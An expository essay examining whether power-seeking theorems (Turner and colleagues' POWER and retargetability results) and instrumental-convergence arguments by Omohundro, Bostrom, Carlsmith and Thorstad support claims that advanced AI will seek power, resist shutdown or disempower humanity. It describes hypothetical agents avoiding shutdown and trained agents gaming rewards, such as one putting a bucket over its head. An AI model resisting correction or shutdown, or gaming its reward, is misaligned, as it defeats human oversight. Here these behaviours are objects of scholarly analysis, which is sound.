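# The gap between valid theorems and the alignment conclusions drawn from them

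## Correct proofs and the claims drawn from them

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some alignment researchers define an idealized agent, prove theorems about its behavior, and use those theorems to argue about existing or future AI systems. Even if the proofs are correct, the argument can fail because it also relies on unproved assumptions.

A theorem is a conditional statement of the form "if these hypotheses hold, then this conclusion follows". Its proof establishes that conditional, but checking the proof cannot show whether the hypotheses are true of anything in the world. Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true.

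### A triangle on the globe

For example, Euclid proves in *Elements of Geometry, Book I, Proposition 32*, edited by Thomas Heath in 1908, that the three angles of any triangle add up to two right angles, or 180 degrees. He extends the side BC of a triangle ABC beyond C to a point D, and draws a line CE through C parallel to AB. The line AC crosses both parallels, so the angle at A equals the angle ACE. The line BD crosses them too, so the angle at B equals the angle ECD. Together with the triangle's own angle at C, these two angles form a straight line, so the three add up to 180 degrees.

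A triangle on a globe can have one side that runs straight from the North Pole to the equator, a second that follows the equator a quarter of the way round, and a third that runs straight back to the pole. *Triangles in Curved Space*, an online tutorial from Felder Books, has readers draw this triangle and find that each angle measures 90 degrees, for a sum of 270.

Euclid's proof is correct, but it needs a parallel to AB through C, and no such parallel exists on a sphere. The nearest thing to a straight line on a sphere is an arc of a great circle (a circle whose centre is the centre of the sphere), and any two great circles cross. So a hypothesis of the theorem fails on the globe, and the theorem implies nothing about the angles of this triangle.

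According to Harvey Mudd College's *Spherical Geometry*, the area of a triangle on a sphere of radius 1 equals the sum of its angles in radians minus π, which is 180 degrees. The angles of the polar triangle, which covers an eighth of the globe, add up to 90 degrees more than 180. For a right-angled triangle in a field with two one-kilometre sides, the excess is less than a millionth of a degree. Surveyors can therefore justify using Euclid's theorem on ground where it does not strictly apply, because they have a formula for the error. Most theorems come without such a formula, so someone who says that the hypotheses hold "nearly enough" is making a further claim that needs its own support.

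### The bridging premise

Philosophers of science call the part of the world that a model represents its "target system", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains. To draw a conclusion about a target system from a theorem, one must add a bridging premise, an unproved statement that the system satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. The theorem establishes that the conclusion holds for anything that satisfies the hypotheses, but its proof gives no support to the claim that this system satisfies them.

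*Geometry and Experience* (Einstein, 1921), a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, describes such a premise for geometry. Einstein said that "as far as the propositions of mathematics refer to reality, they are not certain". The axioms of geometry fix relations among things that mathematicians call "point" and "straight line", and alone they imply nothing about rulers or planks. To draw conclusions about rulers, one must add the proposition that solid bodies can be placed next to one another in the same ways as bodies in Euclid's three-dimensional space. With that addition, geometry becomes a natural science, and measurement can refute it. Einstein credited this view with making relativity possible, since it allowed him to ask whether the added proposition was true. He found that it was false in a rotating frame of reference.

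Einstein also answered an objection that returns, in another form, in arguments about AI. The objection was that theorems about rigid bodies have no bearing on physical ones, because heat and external forces deform every real body. He replied that a physicist can determine the state of a measuring rod accurately enough for it to stand in for a rigid one. On this account, an idealization is acceptable when someone can show that the departure from it is small in the respect that matters.

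### Four ways the step can fail

The globe example shows the simplest failure, in which the theorem's hypotheses are false of the thing it is applied to. This mismatch can be hard to notice. Someone who walks from the pole to the equator without turning left or right has gone straight in every sense that matters to a walker, but the path is not a straight line in Euclid's sense.

That everyday use of "straight" points to another failure, in which a word's ordinary meaning replaces its defined one. Physicists define work as force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force. By that definition, a porter who stands still with a heavy suitcase provably does no work on it. Nobody concludes that the porter should go unpaid, because everyone knows that employers mean something else by "work". People are more likely to confuse the two meanings when the technical one is new and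 the word is charged, such as "power" or "coherent".

People sometimes read a statement about a collection as a statement about one of its members. Nearly all possible orders of a 52-card pack look jumbled, but a new pack is in order, suit by suit, because the manufacturer arranged it that way. The count of possible orders is correct, and it would be a good guide to a well-shuffled pack but not to a new one, because it leaves out how the cards were arranged. Similarly, an argument from "most possible AI systems" to "the system we will get" needs a premise about how developers arrive at a system.

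The remaining failure is to assume that a theorem about an idealized agent also holds for a trained one. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, but children, who learn the game by playing it, often lose. A theorem about perfect play is true of the children only to the extent that they have learned to play almost perfectly, and we have to study the children to find out how close they have come.

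These failures can occur together, and an argument that avoids one may still have another. Seeing where they arise in arguments about AI requires some vocabulary.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In this literature, an agent is roughly a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a similar definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He adds that people disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI system must be an agent, but he thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic ones.

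The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Researchers usually multiply each later reward by a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

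Suppose a chess-playing robot has two states, "playing" and "off". While playing, it can continue or shut itself down, and once off it stays off. The reward is 1 for every step spent playing and 0 for every step spent off, with a discount rate of 0.9. A robot that continues forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while one that shuts down at the first opportunity collects 1. Continuing is therefore the optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as any rule could in the given MDP. If only the reward function changes, so that "off" earns 1 and "playing" earns 0, then continuing forever earns 0, shutting down at once earns 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9, and the optimal policy is to shut down.

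Engineers usually have a trained policy rather than an optimal one. A trained policy is the behaviour that a learning process produces, for instance by adjusting a neural network over many trials so that it earns more reward. It need not be optimal for the reward used in training. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorems on power-seeking in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They acknowledge that even learned policies of superhuman skill are rarely optimal in complex environments, and they expect, but have not proved, that their main conclusions will generalize.

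### Preferences and expected utility

Economists and decision theorists instead start from an agent's preferences, meaning how it ranks its options. A utility function represents this ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of a choice with an uncertain outcome is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices rank options by this average, using one utility function throughout.

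Suppose someone offers a choice between £40 for certain and a fair coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. The toss is worth £50 on average. Anna has a utility of 0 for nothing, 0.6 for £40 and 1 for £100. Her expected utility from the toss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so she takes the £40. Ben's utility is proportional to the money, so he has a utility of 0 for nothing, 0.4 for £40 and 1 for £100. His expected utility from the toss is also 0.5, but that is more than 0.4, so he tosses the coin. Both maximize expected utility. If we know only that someone does this, we know how their choices fit together but very little about what they want. Tarsney, who assumes expected-utility maximization in his own proofs, calls it a substantive assumption about what it means to be instrumentally rational, and notes that it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

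Utility and reward are easy to confuse. In an MDP, each state has a reward, and these rewards are added up over time. A utility function can assign a value to a whole outcome, such as a complete life or a finished game, and that value need not be a sum of values for each moment. Tarsney lists the additive form as one limitation of the existing power-seeking theorems, since agents may have goals that do not fit it.

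### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival or resources, help with a wide range of final goals, and that agents with very different goals will therefore tend to pursue them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged because it can't play chess without power.

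The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated this as a thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He holds that several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom qualifies the thesis, noting for instance that a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy.

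Bostrom's formulation combines a claim that certain things are useful means with a prediction that agents will pursue them. Getting from the claim to the prediction requires assuming that the system has goals, that it can recognize what serves them, and that nothing else in its make-up outweighs the benefit. He addresses the second assumption, saying that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize what serves their goals.

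Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) is a short example of the same structure. It argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when turned off, then you should try to avoid being turned off. Omohundro concludes that chess robots should be self-protective, and reports that his nine-year-old nephew finds the logic easy while "very smart people" go on arguing against it. The logic is valid, but an ordinary chess program searches through board positions and its model of the world contains no power switch, so the premise is false for it. Omohundro could fairly answer that he has other machines in mind. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it, whatever its design. The disagreement is then about which future machines will fit that definition,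 and some of his critics may have been disputing that all along.

Tarsney sets out the further premises needed to get from instrumental convergence to the conclusion that advanced AI threatens catastrophe. One is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before deployment, that training has removed a system's tendency to seek power. Another is that a system of superhuman ability that valued power as a means would endanger humanity. Tarsney defends only the claim that power is a convergent goal, and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

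### Why alignment theory is exposed to the problem

Theoretical alignment research often can't test its assumptions against the systems it concerns, because those systems do not yet exist. An engineer who relies on a theorem about elastic beams can load a beam and see whether it bends as predicted. If the steel differs too much from the theorem's idealized material, the engineer will find out. Bostrom's paper is mostly about a hypothetical agent that reasons about means and ends far better than any human, and nobody can test such an agent. Experiments on present AI systems do bear on the question, but only if we also assume that later systems will resemble present ones in the relevant way.

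Researchers can and should check the proof, but the check covers only what happens inside the formalism. A referee can correctly approve every line of Euclid's argument without considering whether it applies to a globe. The danger is that justified confidence in the theorem then spreads to the accompanying claim about the world.

Two bodies of work show the gap between valid theorems and the conclusions drawn from them. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend to seek power, as they define it, in MDPs with certain symmetries. Their theorems have become a standard reference in the debate over whether AI agents will seek power. Omohundro claimed in a talk that any agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility or else be open to exploitation, losing resources for no benefit by its own lights. That claim draws on a separate family of results in decision theory. Tarsney is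 among the philosophers who doubt that arguments of this kind establish what the people using them need to show.

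## What the power-seeking theorems prove

In a 2021 NeurIPS paper, Turner and colleagues start from a Markov decision process with no reward function, which leaves only the environment's states and the moves between them. They hold this layout fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for many reward functions and which for few. Whether their theorems apply depends on the shape of the layout.

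### A layout with eight states

The paper's running example has eight states. The table lists them under simpler labels than the paper's.

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | End, L0 or R0 |
| End | End |
| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |

The agent can go from Start straight to End, where it stays forever, or enter a left or right branch. The branches are identical except that the agent can stay at R2 indefinitely, but from L2 it must go back to L1.

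Most people would say that the agent has more options on the right. Turner and colleagues make this exact by recording, for each policy, how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. This record is the policy's state-visit distribution:

f(γ) = Σ γ^t × (probability of being in each state at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

With a discount rate γ of 0.9, an agent that stays at L1 forever has 10 discounted visits to L1 and none to any other state. An agent that starts at L1 and alternates between L1 and L2 has 5.26 discounted visits to L1 and 4.74 to L2. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward. If the reward is 0.2 at L1 and 0.8 at L2, staying has a value of 2 and alternating has a value of 4.84.

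F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from a state s. F(End) has one element. F(L1) has two, one for staying and one for alternating. F(R1) has three, for staying, alternating with R2, and moving to R2 and staying there. Alternating is never the uniquely best choice at R1, since the agent does at least as well by staying in whichever of the two states has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such a distribution dominated, and they write F_nd(s) for the set without its dominated distributions.

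### The definition of POWER

Let V*_R(s, γ) be the value of the best entry on the menu at s when the reward function is R. Turner and colleagues treat this number as the agent's ability to achieve the goal R, and they average it over many goals. With two corrections, the average becomes POWER:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a distribution D with bounded rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being at s, which the agent can't affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into a reward per step. Without it, the average would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

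Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At End the agent collects the same reward forever, so the POWER of End is the average of a single draw, 1/2. At R1 the agent can spend every later step in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3.

L1 takes slightly more work. If L1 pays more than L2, the agent stays. If L2 pays more, the best the agent can do is visit it every other step. In both cases the reward per step from then on is

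(max(R(L1), R(L2)) + γR(L1)) / (1 + γ)

and since the larger of two draws averages 2/3 and a single draw averages 1/2, the POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 this is (0.667 + 0.45)/1.9, or 0.588. So End has a POWER of 0.5, L1 has 0.588 and R1 has 0.667.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER. At Start, with the same rewards and discount rate, going left leads to a state with a POWER of 0.588 (L0 has the same POWER as L1) and going right leads to one with 0.667, so going right seeks more POWER. POWER is a defined quantity that may not match what people mean by power.

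These numbers depend on the distribution D. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that gives a reward of 1 at End and 0 elsewhere, then End has a POWER of 1, while L1 and R1 have a POWER of 0. Anyone who claims that R1 has more POWER than End must therefore say for which distributions this holds.

### Copies, orbits and "most"

Turner and colleagues relabel the states to avoid choosing one distribution. They swap L0 with R0, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2. Staying at L1 then becomes staying at R1, and alternating between L1 and L2 becomes alternating between R1 and R2. Both are available at R1, so the options at R1 include a copy of every option at L1. R1 also has one more option, moving to R2 and staying there.

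The definition of a copy requires a relabelling that reproduces the visit numbers exactly at every discount rate and is an involution, meaning that doing it twice restores every label.

A relabelling also acts on rewards, by changing which state gets which reward. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all the variants that one can make in this way, and the orbit of a distribution over reward functions is defined similarly. "Most" is then a comparison of two counts within each orbit. POWER at s is greater than or equal to POWER at s′ for most distributions, written POWER(s) ≥most POWER(s′), if every orbit satisfies

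(number of members that give s more POWER) ≥ (number of members that give s′ more POWER)

The paper compares this to a vote. Members for which the two states tie count as abstentions, and an even split is enough for "most".

The 28 reward functions that assign 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the other six form one orbit. R1 has more POWER than L1 for 11 of them, L1 has more for 9, and the two are equal for 8. The difference of two comes from the members that put one reward at L2 and the other at R1 or R2. An agent at R1 can then collect 1 at every step, but an agent at L1 can collect its reward only every other step, which gives L1 a POWER of 0.526 at γ = 0.9. For the eight reward functions that assign 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, R1 has more POWER for two, L1 has more for two, and the two are equal for four.

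### The two main results for discounted rewards

The result about states is that if F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then

POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ)

for every discount rate from 0 to 1. Its hypotheses are that the MDP is finite, that the rewards are bounded and that the copy exists. If the menu at s also has a non-dominated entry outside the copy, then for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1 the reverse inequality fails, so s wins outright in at least one orbit.

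The proof pairs each reward function that gives L1 more POWER than R1 with one that gives R1 more. It does this by swapping the rewards in L1's branch with those of its copy in R1's branch. An agent at R1 can then follow the copy of whatever was best at L1 and collect the same reward. An agent at L1 can earn only what the copy would have earned at R1 before the swap, which was less, so R1 now has more POWER. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions give R1 more POWER as give L1 more.

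The other result compares two actions at a state s, an action a that keeps more options open and an alternative a′. The conclusion has two parts, and each needs its own condition in addition to the copying condition.

- The visit distributions of policies that take a at s must contain a copy of the visit distributions of policies that take a′.
- For the POWER half, the agent must have no way back to s after taking a′.
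- For the optimality half, the agent must have no way to reach the states beyond a and a′ except by taking a or a′ at s, or an action with identical effects.

Given these, for every discount rate from 0 to 1,

E[POWER after a] ≥most E[POWER after a′]

P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal)

where P is the probability that a reward function drawn from D has an optimal policy that takes the action. In the eight-state layout, all three conditions hold at Start when a is going right and a′ is going left. Right is therefore optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as left is.

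The same result does not cover the choice between going right and going to End. An agent that goes to End spends all its remaining steps there, whereas an agent that goes right must first pass through R0, where it can't stay, so no relabelling of states turns one option into the other. The paper's conclusion about shutdown is instead for agents that do not discount future reward.

### Agents that care only about the long run

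An agent that maximizes average reward ignores the reward it collects along the way and considers only where it will spend its time in the long run. Turner and colleagues describe each long-run outcome by the share of time the agent spends in each state, which they call a recurrent state distribution. From Start, the agent can settle at End, L1, R1 or R2, or alternate between states within one of the branches.

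Their theorem for this case compares two sets of endings, D and D′. If D contains a copy of D′, and the other non-dominated endings share no states with D or D′, then for most reward functions an optimal ending lies in D rather than in D′. A corollary is that if the agent can settle for good in more than one state, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. In the eight-state layout with independent uniform rewards, End is the best place to finish about 24 per cent of the time.

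The argument about shutdown comes from this corollary. Designers often model shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. For most reward functions, the agent's best ending lies elsewhere, so it must avoid shutdown. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while going right leads to thousands of possible endings.

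The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, and the route there may not favor POWER. An appendix to the paper gives a small layout in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. In this layout, seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. So the claim that optimal policies tend to seek POWER is not true by definition, and it fails in some layouts.

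The paper ends by warning that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further, writing that most agent goals conflict with ours and that his theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorems count members of orbits, and concluding "very probably" from such a count requires an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have.

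### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The vote-pairing proof uses optimality only to guarantee that swapping rewards also swaps what the agent does. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* assumes that property directly and drops optimality.

One example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, the ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can finish with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and he picks the one with the highest utility.

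| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Two of the six orders favour death and four favour survival. Swapping the utility of death with that of either the apple or the cherry turns each order that favours death into one that favours survival. The four orders produced this way are all different.

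The general version replaces the utilities with any parameter θ that steers a decision rule. Write p(X | θ) for the probability that the rule picks an outcome in the set X. The rule is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for every θ that makes A more likely than B, there are n permutations of θ that each make B more likely than A. The permuted parameters must be allowed values of θ, and no two of them may coincide, even when they come from different starting points. The theorem is then

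p(B | θ) ≥most p(A | θ), by a factor of n

so that in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. For the proof, send each parameter that favours A to its n permuted versions. They all favour B and none of them is counted twice, so there must be at least n times as many. In the Pac-Man example n is 2.

The decision rule need not be sensible. A Pac-Man who always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also dies in two orders and survives in four. If he instead picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3, he is certain to survive in the two orders that give death a utility of 0 and equally likely to die or survive in the other four, so no order makes death more likely than survival. Turner and Tadepalli also give a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it chooses survival for the other five. A rule that chooses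 death whatever its parameter is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove that decision rules are retargetable if they depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

Survival has the higher count because the model contains two surviving outcomes and one death. By the same reasoning, death would have the higher count in a model with three ways of dying and two of surviving.

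### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because it rarely gives any reward. The paper's argument becomes less formal as it moves from simple decision rules towards reinforcement learning.

The player has five possible first actions, and the paper compares climbing down with the other four. An agent that takes whichever first action has the highest reward is retargetable in four ways, so at least four times as many reward functions in each orbit favour the other actions as favour climbing down. The main text gives what it calls a heuristic argument that the same holds for an agent that learns the rewards by trial and error. After enough trials, this agent almost always knows the best action,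 so it behaves much like the first agent. A more careful analysis in an appendix confirms the factor of four.

The next question is whether the player leaves the first room. Suppose the reward depends only on the screen the player sees at step 1,000, and the agent picks the best screen it can reach. Far more screens require leaving the room than staying in it, because they show other rooms and other combinations of items and points. The main text calls its argument semi-formal, and an appendix proves the result, with n equal to the number of "leave" screens divided by the number of "stay" screens, rounded down.

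These two analyses can give opposite results. Suppose that the player will die unless he climbs down at once. If the parameters attach rewards to first actions, most of them lead him to do something else, and he dies. If they attach rewards to final outcomes, most of them lead him to climb down and survive. So anyone who applies the theorem to a real system has to know what the system's parameters attach to. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and also less useful in practice.

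Choosing the best screen at step 1,000 would require searching every thousand-step plan, which nobody does. The last stage therefore covers reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for each item the player holds at the end. The 2015 deep Q-network never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of item rewards can send it elsewhere, and the theorem does not apply. The paper then considers a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. If that algorithm trains a player to stay in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes the player leave to get the sword.

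*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* says only that Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that searches far more widely, is "probably" good enough at exploring to be more retargetable still. The paper labels as speculation both the general claim that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable and the idea that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent. The second idea would extend the result to trained networks in the real world.

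### Which environments satisfy the hypotheses

The theorems on optimal policies led to a long dispute in online comments on Turner's work. One critic complained that the paper has about twenty definitions that build on one another but no plain description of the environments it covers. The critic also rejected the usual summary that most reward functions favour whichever action leaves more options. Turner replied that the theorems hold for every finite MDP with the symmetries specified in the formal statements. He agreed that the paper should have explained the conditions more clearly.

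The critic's main example was randomness. Suppose one ghost in a Pac-Man game always moves at random, and the state includes the ghosts' positions. Immediate death leads to one final state with certainty. If Pac-Man survives the next step, no policy can guarantee any particular final state, because the ghost might be anywhere. A copy has to match the probabilities exactly, so nothing Pac-Man can do after surviving copies the certain outcome of dying. The critic is right about the theorem's requirements. The paper states that its theorems apply to stochastic environments, and formally they do, but in most such environments the copying condition will fail. The paper's own Pac-Man example works because the ghosts move predictably whenever they can kill.

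A toy example shows how much this matters. Going left permanently switches the agent off. Going right leads to a room with two buttons, one for outcome X and one for outcome Y, both also permanent. The agent's objective is average reward. If the buttons are reliable, the endings on the right contain a copy of the ending on the left, and the theorem applies. Now suppose that each button gives the intended outcome 60 per cent of the time and the other outcome 40 per cent, and consider the orbit of reward functions that assign 0 to one of the five states and 1 to the rest.

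- If the 0 is at "off", going right is better.
- If the 0 is at X or at Y, the agent gets 1 by switching off and at most 0.6 by going right, so going left is better.
- If the 0 is at the start or in the room, the choices tie.

Left wins this vote by two to one, even though the agent has two choices on the right and none on the left. So the popular summary is false for this layout. The theorem's hypothesis does not hold here, and neither does its conclusion.

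Turner replied to such worries that an environment with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. He sketched an argument that, for uniformly distributed rewards, small changes in the layout make only small changes to how often an action is optimal. The toy layout supports this. With independent uniform rewards, going right is optimal 67 per cent of the time if the buttons are reliable, 66 per cent if they work 99 per cent of the time, and 53 per cent if they work 60 per cent of the time. But when the buttons work 99 per cent of the time, two-thirds of the reward functions in the orbit above still favour switching off, though only by a hundredth. The published paper concedes that irregular randomness makes the copying condition hard to satisfy, and leaves "almost similar" environments to future work.

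The critic also objected that the theorems do not handle loops and reversible actions. One example was like a one-way street with five stopping places, where the agent can stay at each or drive on and the last place is shutdown. Driving on always reduces POWER because the agent can't go back. With independent uniform rewards and no discounting, POWER falls from 5/6 at the first place to 4/5 at the second. But the first place has the highest reward in only one fifth of the possible orderings, so optimal policies usually drive on and lose POWER.

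Turner replied that the argument about actions requires that the endings following the two actions not overlap. This layout does not meet that condition, because an agent that waits at the first place can still reach every ending further on. He added that the theorem about endings gives the right answer even here, since most reward functions make it best to stop somewhere before shutdown. Both points agree with the theorem's statement. The paper does not state the non-overlap condition in plain terms, but it does caution that its theorem covers destinations and not routes, and it describes the safe case as a fork in the road.

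Reversible actions raise the same problem. If the agent can undo an action, it can still do afterwards whatever it could do before, so the two sets of endings overlap. The paper also proves that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, that is at most 0.01, so the agent can gain almost no POWER from such moves. The critic went too far in saying that the theorems do not apply at all in states with reversible actions. The theorem about endings still applies to a robot that can wander back and forth between rooms, and the paper gives a layout with three similar rooms as an example of a suitable environment.

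Another objection was that the results depend on how the states are described. If each state includes a complete log of the agent's past actions, the states form an evenly branching tree, and all of them have the same POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed. Turner accepted this, and agreed that most reward functions over such states would not favour any particular kind of action. But he argued that the log is artificial, because it would go on recording the agent's "actions" after its destruction, and that the goals people want to give agents do not look like arbitrary functions of a log.

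Turner defended his emphasis on shutdown by saying that death automatically satisfies the non-overlap condition, since a dead agent can do nothing else. That is correct, but the corollary about shutdown also assumes that the agent could settle in at least one other state and stay there forever with certainty. An agent can do this in a video game with predictable ghosts. A robot's surroundings keep changing whatever the robot does, so a detailed model of them is unlikely to contain such a state. A coarser model might, but someone would have to show that the details it leaves out do not matter.

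## Power as a defined quantity and power over people

Even if someone produced a model of a robot's surroundings to which the theorems apply, the theorems would be about the robot's POWER, its average ability to achieve many different goals. People who worry about AI systems taking power usually mean control over other people, against their wishes. Turner and colleagues take their notion from philosophers who treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so that money is power and someone under physical restraint has very little. The definition doesn't mention other people, and their running example contains only one agent.

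A cleaning robot must choose one of two museum wings and cannot go back. The east wing has two galleries and the west wing has four. Within a wing, the robot can stay where it is or move to any other gallery in one step. If each gallery's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot's POWER is 2/3 in the east wing, the average of the larger of two draws, and 4/5 in the west wing, the average of the largest of four. Going west gives the robot more POWER without making anyone in the museum worse off.

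Suppose the robot permanently locks itself and a night guard in a storeroom. Its POWER falls to 1/2, because it has only one state left, but it now has a good deal of power over the guard.

The two kinds of power may still go together in the real world, since a robot that ran the museum's locks and payroll would probably have more of both. But the claim that capable AI systems would raise their POWER by taking control away from people is a bridging premise.

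### Where the argument for catastrophe needs power

Joseph Carlsmith set out the best-known version of that argument in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, labels its six steps, which concern the years up to 2070:

1. **Possibility:** it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant sense.
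2. **Incentives:** people have strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment Difficulty:** aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Power-Seeking:** some of these misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. **Disempowerment:** the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. **Catastrophe:** this loss is an existential catastrophe.

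Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, while Thorstad states them without the conditions. Instrumental convergence supports the fourth step, on the grounds that power helps agents achieve many different goals. It also supports the third, because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

The fourth step is explicitly about power over humans. Carlsmith also says, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". That is true of POWER, but being true almost by definition makes the claim less informative. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow observes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then power is trivially worth having. Cost-free birthday candles are also worth having in this sense, yet nobody expects superintelligent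 machines to carry them. He adds that on this definition an AI system could gain power without humanity losing any.

### Three claims about pursuing power

Thorstad splits Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity and amount to an existential catastrophe. He argues that the fifth and sixth steps of Carlsmith's argument need this claim, whereas many statements of instrumental convergence give only Goal Realization.

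Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow adds that being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he would probably fail. So something can help an agent achieve its goals (Goal Realization) even if the agent isn't likely to pursue it (Goal Pursuit). The step from pursuit to catastrophe can also fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

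Thorstad may be asking for more than Carlsmith needs, because Carlsmith's fourth step concerns only some misaligned systems, and one could be enough for a disaster. But someone who relies on a few exceptional systems can no longer appeal to what most agents would do, and has to explain why those few would exist.

One could reply to the bank example that a misaligned AI system might not have Thorstad's scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Carlsmith's argument depends on systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that value something else so much that it outweighs this concern.

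Thorstad grants that training goes wrong in smaller ways. One simulated agent, whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He thinks many of these failures depend on the systems being very simple, and that language models understand morality and instructions well enough to avoid most of them. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that the model knows the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own plans. Thorstad's main conclusion doesn't depend on this exchange, since he claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

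### Premise shifting

Thorstad then asks whether the theorems of Turner and colleagues could establish it instead. Two of his three objections concern the counting of reward functions. The third, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different step of Carlsmith's argument.

The theorems bear most directly on avoiding shutdown. In Carlsmith's argument, that result is most useful at the fifth step, where someone might object that we could simply switch off a system that tried to take over, and the reply is that it would resist. But both the objection and the reply assume a system that is already trying to take over, which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to give us a reason to expect.

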